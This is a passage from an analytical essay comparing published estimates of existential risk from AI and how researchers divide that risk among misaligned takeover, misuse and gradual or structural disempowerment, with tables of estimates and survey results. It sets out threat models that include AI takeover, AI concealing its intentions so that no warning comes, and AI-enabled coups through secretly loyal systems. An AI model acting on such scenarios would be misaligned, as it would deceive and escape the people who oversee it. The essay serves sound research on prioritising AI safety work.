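Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people stage coups, makes that case at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If machines earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If machines do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax them anyway. Rich humans would still decide which culture to pay for. He adds that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful advisers would warn them in time. At worst, these people could retreat to a bunker while their AI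 systems competed on their behalf, and come out later to control the proceeds.

Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That outcome would make up about 9% of the risk from these three sources if he meant ten times less likely than the other two combined, or about 5% if he meant ten times less likely than each. Those figures could understate the structural share of his estimate, because he accepts that markets might strip most people of power without anybody trying to seize it. He counts that outcome as concentration of power, but somebody else could count it as structural.

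Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The English king once had a say in what customs duties his officials collected and could spend the money. Today's tax authority still acts in the king's name, but he has almost no influence over it. Something similar could happen to the owners of an AI economy. Kulveit also argued that culture doesn't simply follow money, and mentioned anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence what some of the richest Americans think.

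He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, politicians might end up approving decisions they no longer really made. If it served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. This is a good question for anyone who says alignment is solved, because "doing what its operator wants" doesn't identify the operator. But only the first outcome would gradually disempower everyone, and Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice and change the system's goals.

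Another commenter spotted a weakness in the royal example, which is that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's allies drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. If AI systems displaced human rulers like that, it would look more like the usual picture of takeover.

Another co-author gave a different reason why elites might give up control. A leader could accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it likes with what they leave behind. The bargain gives the leader an immediate advantage, which pressures rivals to make one too. Even when everyone would gain from a truce, there may be no obvious way to divide the gains. Unlike the story of the king, this explanation applies even when the people in charge understand what is happening.

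How much of the world's wealth stays under human control depends heavily on whether keeping AI under control has a one-off cost or one that recurs every year. In an invented example, human-controlled businesses begin with half the world's wealth and uncontrolled ones with the other half. If control costs the first group a tenth of its wealth once, and both then grow equally fast, its share falls to 47% and stays there. If control instead means that the first group grows at 20% a year while the second grows at 30%, the first group's share falls to about 2% after fifty years. Greenblatt named this as a central disagreement. He expected something close to a one-off cost and thought his opponents were assuming a permanent one.

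Some of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developers want and approve, and handles conflicts between their wishes without egregious mistakes. In that case, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He finds the argument most convincing when AI is slightly less aligned than this, so that it doesn't seek power but isn't fully truthful either. In the scenario he wrote to make the strongest case for the paper, about twenty leading companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, and customers who insist on the truth are a shrinking minority. He found this more plausible than he had expected, although he doubted that AI would stay half-aligned for years while millions of superhuman systems were working on alignment.

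### A similar share of a much smaller total

Kulveit's apparent estimate from 2023 and Critch's from 2024 assign a similar share of the risk to the same category, although Critch's total is about three times as large.

| | Total | Structural part | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit (apparently), 2023 | 20–30% | more than 10–15 points | more than half |
| Critch, October 2024 | about 85% | about 50 points | 59% |
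| Duvenaud, August 2025 | 70–80% | not given | not given |

If we divide the middle of Kulveit's range, 25%, in the same proportions as Critch's estimate, structural failure accounts for about 15 points and everything else for 10. The chance of structural failure if humanity avoids the other dangers is then 15 in 90, or 17%, compared with 77% for Critch. Both men think many interacting systems are a bigger threat than one rogue system, but Kulveit expected people to cope with them most of the time. The difference may be even larger, because Critch was counting only extinction and Kulveit's comment didn't define doom.

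Critch doubted that humans would keep enough power to protect themselves, whereas Kulveit was counting on substantial efforts to avoid disaster and on AI making it easier for people to cooperate. He may be less confident now. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but he does not appear to have published a new estimate since.

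## Low takeover estimates that leave more risk to misuse and other causes

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. He gives about an 8% chance that people's use of AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way in the near future. If the two figures don't overlap, his total is about 10.6%, and takeover makes up about a quarter of it. Kulveit's total was also fairly modest and came mostly from risks other than takeover, but he was worried about many AI systems interacting, whereas Adelstein's wording mainly suggests misuse.

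### Five chances to avoid takeover

Adelstein gave these figures in a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could prevent a takeover and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent a takeover | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
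| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein differs most from the book on the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. Adelstein answers that evolution did nothing to prepare humans for contraception, while developers deliberately train AI to be friendly in many situations. He also points out that models' written reasoning had shown no serious plans for takeover, at a stage when the models weren't capable enough to hide them. This is some evidence about present systems, but weaker evidence about systems that would have a good chance of succeeding.

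He expects a near miss because a power-seeking AI should at some point be capable enough to attempt a takeover but not to succeed. People closed nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and he thinks they would react at least as strongly to an AI that took over a city. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make such a clumsy mistake. They say any warning would come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it.

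In January 2026, Adelstein raised the chance that AI could kill everyone from 70% to 80%, after learning that a model could probably run on a home computer. This moved his total estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%.

He offers no such chain for the 8%. "Used" suggests a person with a purpose, such as a terrorist or a would-be dictator, but permanent disempowerment "in other ways" could also include a slow loss of influence that nobody intended. The structural share is zero if all 8 points are misuse, 19% if 2 are structural, and 75% if all 8 are. Adelstein also thinks most of the value at stake will be lost in futures where humanity survives but does much less well than it could have. Some of those futures would count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, and including them would further reduce takeover's share.

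### MacAskill's range and his other dangers

In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", a summary Adelstein says he agrees with. MacAskill was describing a broad position that he believes he shares with Christiano, Shulman and others, and his own estimate is lower. When asked about misaligned AI in March 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that he put existential risk from AI at 1–10%.

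He is relatively optimistic partly because he expects a slower intelligence explosion than some others do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, rather than ten or more. He still assigns a probability of perhaps 10–20% to much larger explosions, and says he could easily change his mind.

MacAskill's comment mentions other existential-level challenges, including coups and concentration of power. His longer list of "grand challenges" in the interview adds new weapons, values that become impossible to change, the treatment of digital minds, the division of space, and competitive pressures that favour harmful behaviour. Some of these are misuse and some are structural, such as a missile shield good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. MacAskill thinks nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction today,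 but an economy a thousand times larger could build far more warheads.

He gave no probabilities for these challenges, and not all of them are existential risks. A challenge qualifies if society's response could change the expected value of the future by as little as 0.1%.

MacAskill argued that optimism about alignment makes the other dangers more important because takeover matters less and humanity is more likely to survive long enough to face them. Adelstein's figures show how large the effect can be. His estimates imply an 8.2% chance of catastrophe by other means if takeover is avoided, and these other dangers make up 75% of his total risk. Someone who accepted the 8.2% but put takeover at 70% would give them only about 2.5 percentage points, or 3% of the total.

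### Estimates for AI-enabled coups

MacAskill considers a takeover by humans comparable in importance to a takeover by AI. Importance also depends on how bad the outcome would be, so we can't infer from this how likely he thinks a coup is. Tom Davidson, in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up", and said his estimate for AI takeover was about the same.

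*AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's summary of a report he helped write, describes three ways such a coup might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to them, and have each generation pass that loyalty on to the next. A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

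Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into AI systems. He also doubted it would work, because military equipment would run on hundreds of specialised AI systems and contractors might notice tampering with the designs. He gave each of these two steps about 40%, which makes 16% for both, and called the result roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, since a president could also stage a coup and perhaps the two routes should be added together. If each had a 10% chance, the total would be at most 20%.

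None of these figures is an estimate of existential catastrophe. A coup in one country might not last or spread. But the 10% also leaves out China and Russia, where Davidson thinks leaders are more likely to use AI to entrench themselves. If it is still a fair guide to the global risk, his estimates come to about 10% for takeover, 10% for misuse and, judging by his earlier comparison, only 1% or 2% for humans losing power without either.

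Coups and AI takeovers are also connected. Participants in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a successful human coup would reduce the remaining risk of AI takeover. But the same conditions could make both more likely. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that someone planning a coup would want to spread their AI through the military faster than they otherwise would, and Davidson agreed. If that AI turned out to have goals of its own, an attempted coup could become an AI takeover.

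### When most of the danger needs no superintelligence

The blog post *On AI Doom* (2026), signed "Matt", has a similar split with a larger total. Matt puts the chance of AI takeover over the next 15 years at about 7%, and the chance of extinction by any AI-related route over "the medium term" at about one in four. If the medium term also means about 15 years, takeover is about 28% of the total.

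Matt puts the chance of extinction at 55% if somebody builds superintelligence and 17% if nobody does. For his overall estimate to be 25%, he must give superintelligence a probability of about 21%. Futures without superintelligence then contribute about 13 of the 25 percentage points. He thinks an AI would probably have to be superintelligent to take over, so hardly any of those 13 points can come from takeover.

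Most of them probably come from misuse. Matt worries about swarms of tiny armed drones and about mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might spread almost anywhere and kill everyone. His account of gradual disempowerment starts with well-aligned AI that is smarter than people, so it belongs mainly in the futures with superintelligence. Those futures contribute about 12 points, including 7 from takeover. If the other 5 or so were all structural, the structural share would be just under a fifth.

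He also lists AI companies racing to cut back on safety as one route to takeover, so part of the 7% could count as structural too.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins, whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, used a longer chain from Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates. Shapira describes the case for doom as a train with eleven stops. Each stop is a reason to reject that case, such as the claim that human-level AI isn't coming soon. Robins estimated how likely each claim was, although he merged two and treated the last, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning, as mostly irrelevant.

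In 2025 he gave a 15% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040 and a 30% chance that intelligence would bring moral goodness. He gave a 20% chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI, a 50% chance that AI would not try to conquer the universe, and a 20% chance that researchers could align a superintelligence. He gave three other claims 1% each.

Only one stop, the claim that "once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace", covers paths other than takeover. Robins gave this claim an 80% chance of being true. If people align superintelligence and then use it to set up a permanent dictatorship, that is a separate route to doom, not a further step towards takeover. Multiplying through all the stops would give only 3.7%, because doom would then require both alignment and the peace after it to fail. Robins used a flowchart instead, which gives 30.63% in one version of his 2025 post. Multiplying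 without the claim about peace gives about 18%, so some of the difference between 18% and 30.63% presumably comes from futures in which alignment succeeds but things still go wrong, though he doesn't say how much.

His reasons for the 80% exclude most structural failure. He cares only about the pleasure and pain of humans and other sentient beings, so gradual disempowerment "seems…fine" to him as long as the AI in charge treats people well. He thought abundance would leave dictators little reason to oppress people, and that war between rival superintelligences was too speculative to comment on. The chain doesn't include an engineered plague released before anyone builds superintelligence.

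By 2026 Robins was citing 37.5% as the previous year's result, and his new answers raised it to 42.22%. Most of the rise in his final estimate came from how he adjusted this number. In 2025 he had multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because forecasters with strong records thought doom very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. Together these cut it by 91%. He called them Bayes factors, but he applied them to the probability, and Bayes factors multiply the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given 5.1% rather than 3.38%.

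In 2026 he dropped two of the three adjustments. He decided that most earlier prophets of doom had been cranks, and that many AI developers were now openly alarmed. He kept the forecasters but gave their median of 0.88% a weight of 60% and his own figure 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins's new answers would have given 3.8% under his old method. He admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would give 9%, and a weight of 40% would give 26%. The two numbers in the average also measure different things. The forecasters were estimating the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins counts any outcome that makes human life significantly and irreversibly worse, including a bloodless takeover.

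### The dispute over multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes the standard criticism of such chains, using a forecast about Donald Trump as its example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying the chances of passing six stages, each set at 50%. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

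Yudkowsky sees three problems. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, the weakness already raised against Carlsmith's chain, so enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely, as when ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

His worst example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could ever be revived. Kaufman, who also discussed the subject in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Another defender pointed out that the multiplication rule is true if every step is necessary and each probability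 takes the earlier steps into account.

Somebody who gives an estimate of 50% without breaking it into steps is still making assumptions about whether ordinary training works and whether people would react to a near miss, but readers can't see what those assumptions are. With Adelstein's chain of steps, a critic can test the effect of a particular disagreement. If the critic thinks ordinary training has no chance of making AI safe but accepts everything else, the estimate for takeover rises to 8.6%, which is still far from Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

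But Adelstein's later steps are vulnerable to the first of Yudkowsky's problems. If ordinary training has produced an AI willing to kill everyone, alignment is harder than Adelstein expected, and the AI systems he hopes will help with the research are less trustworthy. If the better methods fail too, the AI is probably good at hiding its intentions, which makes a useful near miss less likely. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a useful near miss from 60% to 30%, raises the takeover estimate to 9.1%. If the 8% for other dangers stays the same, takeover is slightly more than half of the total.

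The opposite error is to list many separate routes to a disaster and give each a small but plausible probability. Ten independent ways of misusing AI, each with a 1% chance of causing disaster, give a total risk of nearly 10%. Adelstein reached his 2.6% by asking what could stop a takeover at each of five points, but he didn't do the same for a coup or a plague. His 8% is a single judgment, so some of the gap between the two numbers may come from the difference in method.

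## A survey that asked researchers to divide the risk

Critch, Christiano and Ngo's splits differ partly because they each chose their own categories and sorted similar catastrophes differently. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the same list of scenarios to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary the following June, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). Some respondents were independent, and others worked at organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy.

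### Five scenarios and "other"

The survey asked respondents how likely each scenario was, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. The answers are therefore shares of the total risk, which respondents can give as easily whether they put that total at 1% or 90%.

| Scenario | What happens | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
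| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future | 16% |
| Measurable goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% |
| War or misuse | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, or intentionally misuse AI in some other way | 26% |
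| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The averages add up to 101 because of rounding. The influence-seeking and measurable-goals scenarios are the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Respondents' totals for the first three scenarios average 49%, almost the same as takeover's 48% share in the split Christiano published in 2023.

The 26% for war and misuse is less certain. It is what remains after subtracting 49% and 25% from 100%. According to Clarke and colleagues, the average for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse should add up to about 30% or more. The gap probably arises because respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Each average therefore comes from a slightly different group of people, and the six averages can add up to more than 100%.

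The medians are even harder to read as a split because they don't add up to 100%. They were between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", a total of at most 82.5%. The median for the first three scenarios combined was 50%, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%.

In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander described further results from the unpublished full paper. The median respondent put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and individual totals ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. Alexander estimated from the graphs that these differences were roughly 10% against 15%, so profession explains only a little of the disagreement.

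### How far individuals were from the average

The averages are similar, but few respondents thought all the scenarios were about equally likely. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and half gave 5% or less to at least two. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and for some other options that range was twice as wide.

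Another measure of disagreement is how far a typical answer was from the average. The distance was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The actual distance was between a third and two thirds of that.

The respondents did not form two clear camps either. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke and colleagues found only weak correlations. A researcher who gave a large share of the risk to war, for instance, did not reliably give a large share to misuse or a small one to superintelligence. The correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not skipped the scenarios they knew least about.

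Most respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as sure as one is about the odds of a fair die).

Averaging the shares gives every respondent equal weight, whatever their total risk estimate. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 50% and attributes a tenth of it to structural failure, while another puts the total at 1% and attributes nine tenths of it to structural failure. Their average structural share is 50%. But their totals add up to 51 percentage points, and only 5.9 of those, or about 12%, come from structural failure. Respondents' totals were as far apart as 0.1% and 100%, so the survey's average shares could differ a good deal from the shares of the group's average risk.

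### A structural share between zero and 56%

The survey had no category called structural or multipolar failure, so its structural share depends on where one counts war, measurable goals and "other".

War could fit two categories. The survey describes the immediate cause as people's deliberate actions, which suggests misuse. But it refers respondents to the work of Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the term "structural risk" and gave a war of this kind as an example. The measurable goals scenario is just as ambiguous, because Christiano's account of it could count as takeover or as multipolar failure.

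The table below gives half of the 26% to war, because the separate averages for war and misuse were close together.

| What counts as structural | Structural share |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0% |
| War only | 13% |
| Measurable goals only | 18% |
| War and measurable goals | 31% |
| War, measurable goals and all of "other" | 56% |

The top figure is almost certainly too high, because at least a few respondents who explained their "other" scenarios described variations on the three AI takeover scenarios. If "other" is left out, and both war and measurable goals are counted as structural, the share is 31 out of 76, or 41%.

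Zero is also hard to defend, partly because the survey came before Critch published the Production Web in spring 2021 and before the paper on gradual disempowerment came out in 2025. A respondent who already worried that the economy could stop serving people had no obvious place to record that except under measurable goals or "other". Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up.

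In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year of working on AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may find a sudden takeover no less plausible in itself, but now expect another catastrophe to happen first.

### Overlaps and unclear wording

The survey's most serious weakness is that its scenarios overlap. It had rules for some mixed cases. A catastrophe involving measurable goals counted under superintelligence or influence-seeking AI if either also occurred, and misuse during a war counted as war if the war would not have happened without AI. The first rule lowers the structural share, as Critch's rule for mixed cases did in 2024.

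The survey had no rule for other mixtures. For example, if two countries go to war and their influence-seeking AI systems use the chaos to take over, the catastrophe fits two descriptions. Several respondents complained that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The designers had struggled with this before the launch, when they watched about ten people fill in drafts while thinking aloud. One tester would ask them to change whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and the next would ask them to change it back.

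The survey also defined "due to AI" broadly. The phrase covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A reader pointed out that this definition seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if an aligned AI would have prevented it. The designers had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions were unclear, and one respondent remembered not knowing whether to count them. The survey's war scenario covered only catastrophes that developments in AI helped cause, so anyone who counted such a war would have had to put it under "other", which may be one reason that option got the largest share.

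Clarke later concluded that the questions had required more precision than the concepts allowed. Two people could read "AIs pursuing easy-to-measure goals" differently, give different numbers and appear to disagree about the future. He thought the survey should have asked more open questions, such as what the major causes of a catastrophe would be, and that interviews might have worked better for so small a group. The team had also not registered its hypotheses in advance, which he thought was a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of its conclusions.

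One reader calculated from the results that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the harder parts of alignment. One of the survey's authors doubted that the numbers could support this, because the scenarios overlap and a field of work does not correspond to just one of them. Certain kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, so a low structural share would not show that cooperation was unimportant.

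### Surveys since 2021

No later survey or forecasting panel appears to have asked researchers to divide the whole risk in this way. In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only one other survey of AI safety and governance experts, which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran in 2021. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people and got 44 responses. The first asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been, and the median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely this outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%.

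The second question comes close to asking for the risk from failures of intent alignment, but Bensinger did not ask for a total to compare it with. Using the total from the earlier survey would make this part of the risk larger than the whole, because that survey's median was about 10%, a third of Bensinger's figure for the part. The two surveys drew respondents from many of the same organisations. The earlier survey's designers thought several things might explain the gap, including chance and wording, since "drastically less" value sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe" even though the two were meant to be much the same. A split assembled from separate surveys is therefore unreliable.

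Later studies have mostly asked about total risk or particular dangers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares worried experts, who gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, with a sceptical group of mainly expert forecasters, who gave 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the total. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measures how convincing AI experts find various threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. An expert can find two accounts equally convincing and still think one much more likely to happen first. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. Neither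 question distinguishes takeover from misuse.

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is less of a split than it looks. In it, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Assuming that organisations and governments did nothing new about AI, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the centralisation of power, 16.6% from competitive dynamics and about 17% from misaligned AI.

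These five figures already add up to about 94%, and there are 19 more risks. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the categories overlap in practice. A bioweapon made with AI fits both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics means a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the resulting catastrophe could easily count under misalignment too. "Catastrophic" also included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from a different group of between 34 and 163 people. The 2020 averages also came from different groups, because of the rule about skipping scenarios.

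When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive dynamics, a structural risk, fell by more than half, to 7%. Misalignment fell to 9%, and the centralisation of power only to 11%. The experts may have imagined different policies, but they evidently thought that ordinary measures could greatly reduce the risk from a race and do less about power that has begun to concentrate.

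In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked participants about the total risk and their priorities, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Forty-three wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents overall leaned slightly towards putting fewer into preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

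They may have thought that too few people were working on human coups, rather than that a coup was more likely. A critic added that some respondents probably assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. The critic also thought the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, and had recommended essays to them that argued for more work on coups.

*Solving the Right Problem*, a project of the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, may eventually produce a shared list of scenarios. It aims to bring researchers closer to agreement on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The project is still reviewing published threat models and classifications, and is asking researchers to suggest any it has missed.

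## Why the structural share varies so widely

The share of AI risk that researchers attribute to multipolar or structural failure ranges from zero in Ngo's split to as much as 77% in one of Critch's. In the table below, the columns from takeover to unassigned give absolute probabilities, and the last column gives structural failure as a share of each researcher's total.

| Person | Date | Outcome counted | Time span | Takeover | Structural | Misuse | Unassigned | Structural share |
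|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | May 2023 | Extinction | 50 years | 15–25% | about 50% | no category | 5–15% | 63–77% |
| Critch | Oct 2024 | Extinction | to about 2050 | 35% | 50% | no category | none | 59% |
| Christiano | Apr 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | 10 years after powerful AI | 22% | 24%, including misuse | see structural | none | at most 52% |
| Ngo | Apr 2023 | Doom | not given | 24% | no category | 7% | 33% | 0% |
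| Kulveit (apparently) | 2023 | Doom, undefined | not given | not given | more than 10–15% | not given | not given | more than half |
| Davidson | 2025 | AI takeover, coup or loss of power | not given | about 10% | 1–2% | about 10% | none | 5–9% |
| Adelstein | Jan 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "near future" | 2.6% | 8%, including misuse | see structural | none | at most 75% |
| Matt | 2026 | Extinction | about 15 years | 7% | up to 5% | about 13% | none | under 20% |
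| Kokotajlo | Jul 2026 | Very large catastrophe | not given | 70% | not given | not given | not given | at most 30% |

Duvenaud is missing because he gave only a total, and Yudkowsky and Soares are missing because they did not divide their estimates. The average answers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* are consistent with a structural share anywhere from zero to 56%.

Part of this spread would disappear if researchers used the same categories, counted the same outcome and covered the same period. The rest comes mainly from disagreement about whether AI systems will take over early and whether people with obedient AI could still protect themselves from competition.

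### A likely takeover leaves less room for later disasters

Suppose every researcher agreed that humanity has a 50% chance of structural catastrophe if no takeover happens first. They would still report very different structural shares if they disagreed about how likely takeover is.

| Takeover | Futures without takeover | Structural failure (half of those) | Total | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
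| 10% | 90% | 45% | 55% | 82% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

If t is the probability of takeover and s is the probability of structural failure given no takeover, then, with misuse set aside,

structural share = s(1 − t) / [t + s(1 − t)]

The ratio of structural failure to takeover is s × (1 − t)/t, where (1 − t)/t is the odds against takeover. Those odds fall from 9 to one ninth as t rises from 10% to 90%, so the ratio falls by a factor of 81 even if s stays the same.

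Critch's 2024 figures imply that s, the chance of structural catastrophe if there is no takeover, is 77%. Christiano's imply a 31% chance of ruin of any kind in that case. Their structural shares are much closer, at 59% and at most 52%, because Critch also thinks takeover is more likely. If they swapped takeover estimates but kept these conditional chances, Critch's share would rise to 73% and Christiano's maximum would fall to 36%.

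If the chance of takeover is 70%, as Kokotajlo estimates, then even applying Critch's 77% to the remaining 30% gives structural failure only 23 points, a quarter of the total risk. So Kokotajlo's low structural share is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks the economy would become if people kept control of AI. His 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A is better evidence, and it suggests he thinks governments could manage that world fairly well. The order of events can't explain Ngo's zero for structural failure, because his estimate for takeover is almost the same as Christiano's.

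*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the slow loss of human influence as a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats. A researcher who agrees can still report a small structural share if they expect few worlds to survive those threats.

The calculation assumes that takeover comes first. If structural failure came first, with the same probabilities, it would account for 50 points, and takeover would account for 40% of the remaining 50, or 20 points. The total would still be 70%, but the structural share would be 71% instead of 43%. A war that starts because one country is about to obtain superintelligence would come before any takeover, whereas Critch's slow economic decline would mostly come after the danger of an early takeover had passed.

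That decline can happen only if nobody loses control of a powerful system for a decade or more. Commenters on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a copy of Critch's 2024 post, disagreed about whether governments could enforce a pause that long. One thought that algorithms would keep improving even if governments halted large training runs and construction of large new data centres. This commenter thought somebody might be able to build self-improving AI on a home computer within ten years, so governments would eventually have to confiscate powerful PCs and inspect one another's secret military sites. Another agreed that a ten-year pause would be difficult but thought even one year would substantially improve humanity's chances. If the first commenter is right, then in most scenarios where Critch's process has time to run its course, alignment has turned out to be manageable.

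The same effect may also appear in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field. Respondents who gave an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into preventing misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards putting in fewer. However, the question was about resources rather than shares of risk, and respondents with earlier dates also tended to give slightly higher total risks.

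Two people who agree completely about structural failure can still give very different structural shares because they disagree about takeover.

### The same scenario in a different category

One way to see how much the categories matter is to reclassify part of each person's estimate and leave the forecast alone.

| Person | Share as published | Change in classification | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
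| Critch, 2024 | 59% | Industrial dehumanization counts as misalignment | 0% |
| Christiano | at most 52% | Takeover by successor systems counts as structural | at most 67% |
| Ngo | 0% | Takeover that grows out of a political struggle counts as structural | up to 77% |
| Kokotajlo | at most 30% | Takeover that an international agreement would prevent counts as structural | about 80% |

These changes almost reverse the ranking. Critch's share goes from the highest of the four to the lowest, and Kokotajlo, whose position is usually the opposite of Critch's, ends up with the highest.

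When Kosoy and Christiano called the Production Web's software misaligned, they in effect argued for moving the 50 points in Critch's figures to misalignment. Critch has reason to disagree, because no single human or machine causes the extinctions in his 2021 post, and some of the machines in the 2024 version obey people who accept human extinction. Moving all 50 points is therefore too much. Moving half of them would make the structural share 29%.

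Christiano's 7% for successor systems could count as either structural or takeover. The case for structural is that nobody's original system misbehaved, and a company that refused to let its AI design a successor might lose to one that allowed it. The case for takeover is that systems with their own goals end up in charge. Moving the 7 points from takeover to structural leaves 15 points for takeover and 31 for everything else, or 67% of the 46-point total. If war and terrorism count as misuse, the move raises the structural share from 33% to 48%.

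The new figure for Ngo is an upper limit because it assumes that all 24 points for takeover come from scenarios that start with a domestic political conflict. He described such a takeover only as the most plausible scenario he knew. Kokotajlo's 80% comes from the earlier estimate that a deal between the United States and China would remove about four fifths of the risk, and it assumes that takeover makes up his whole total.

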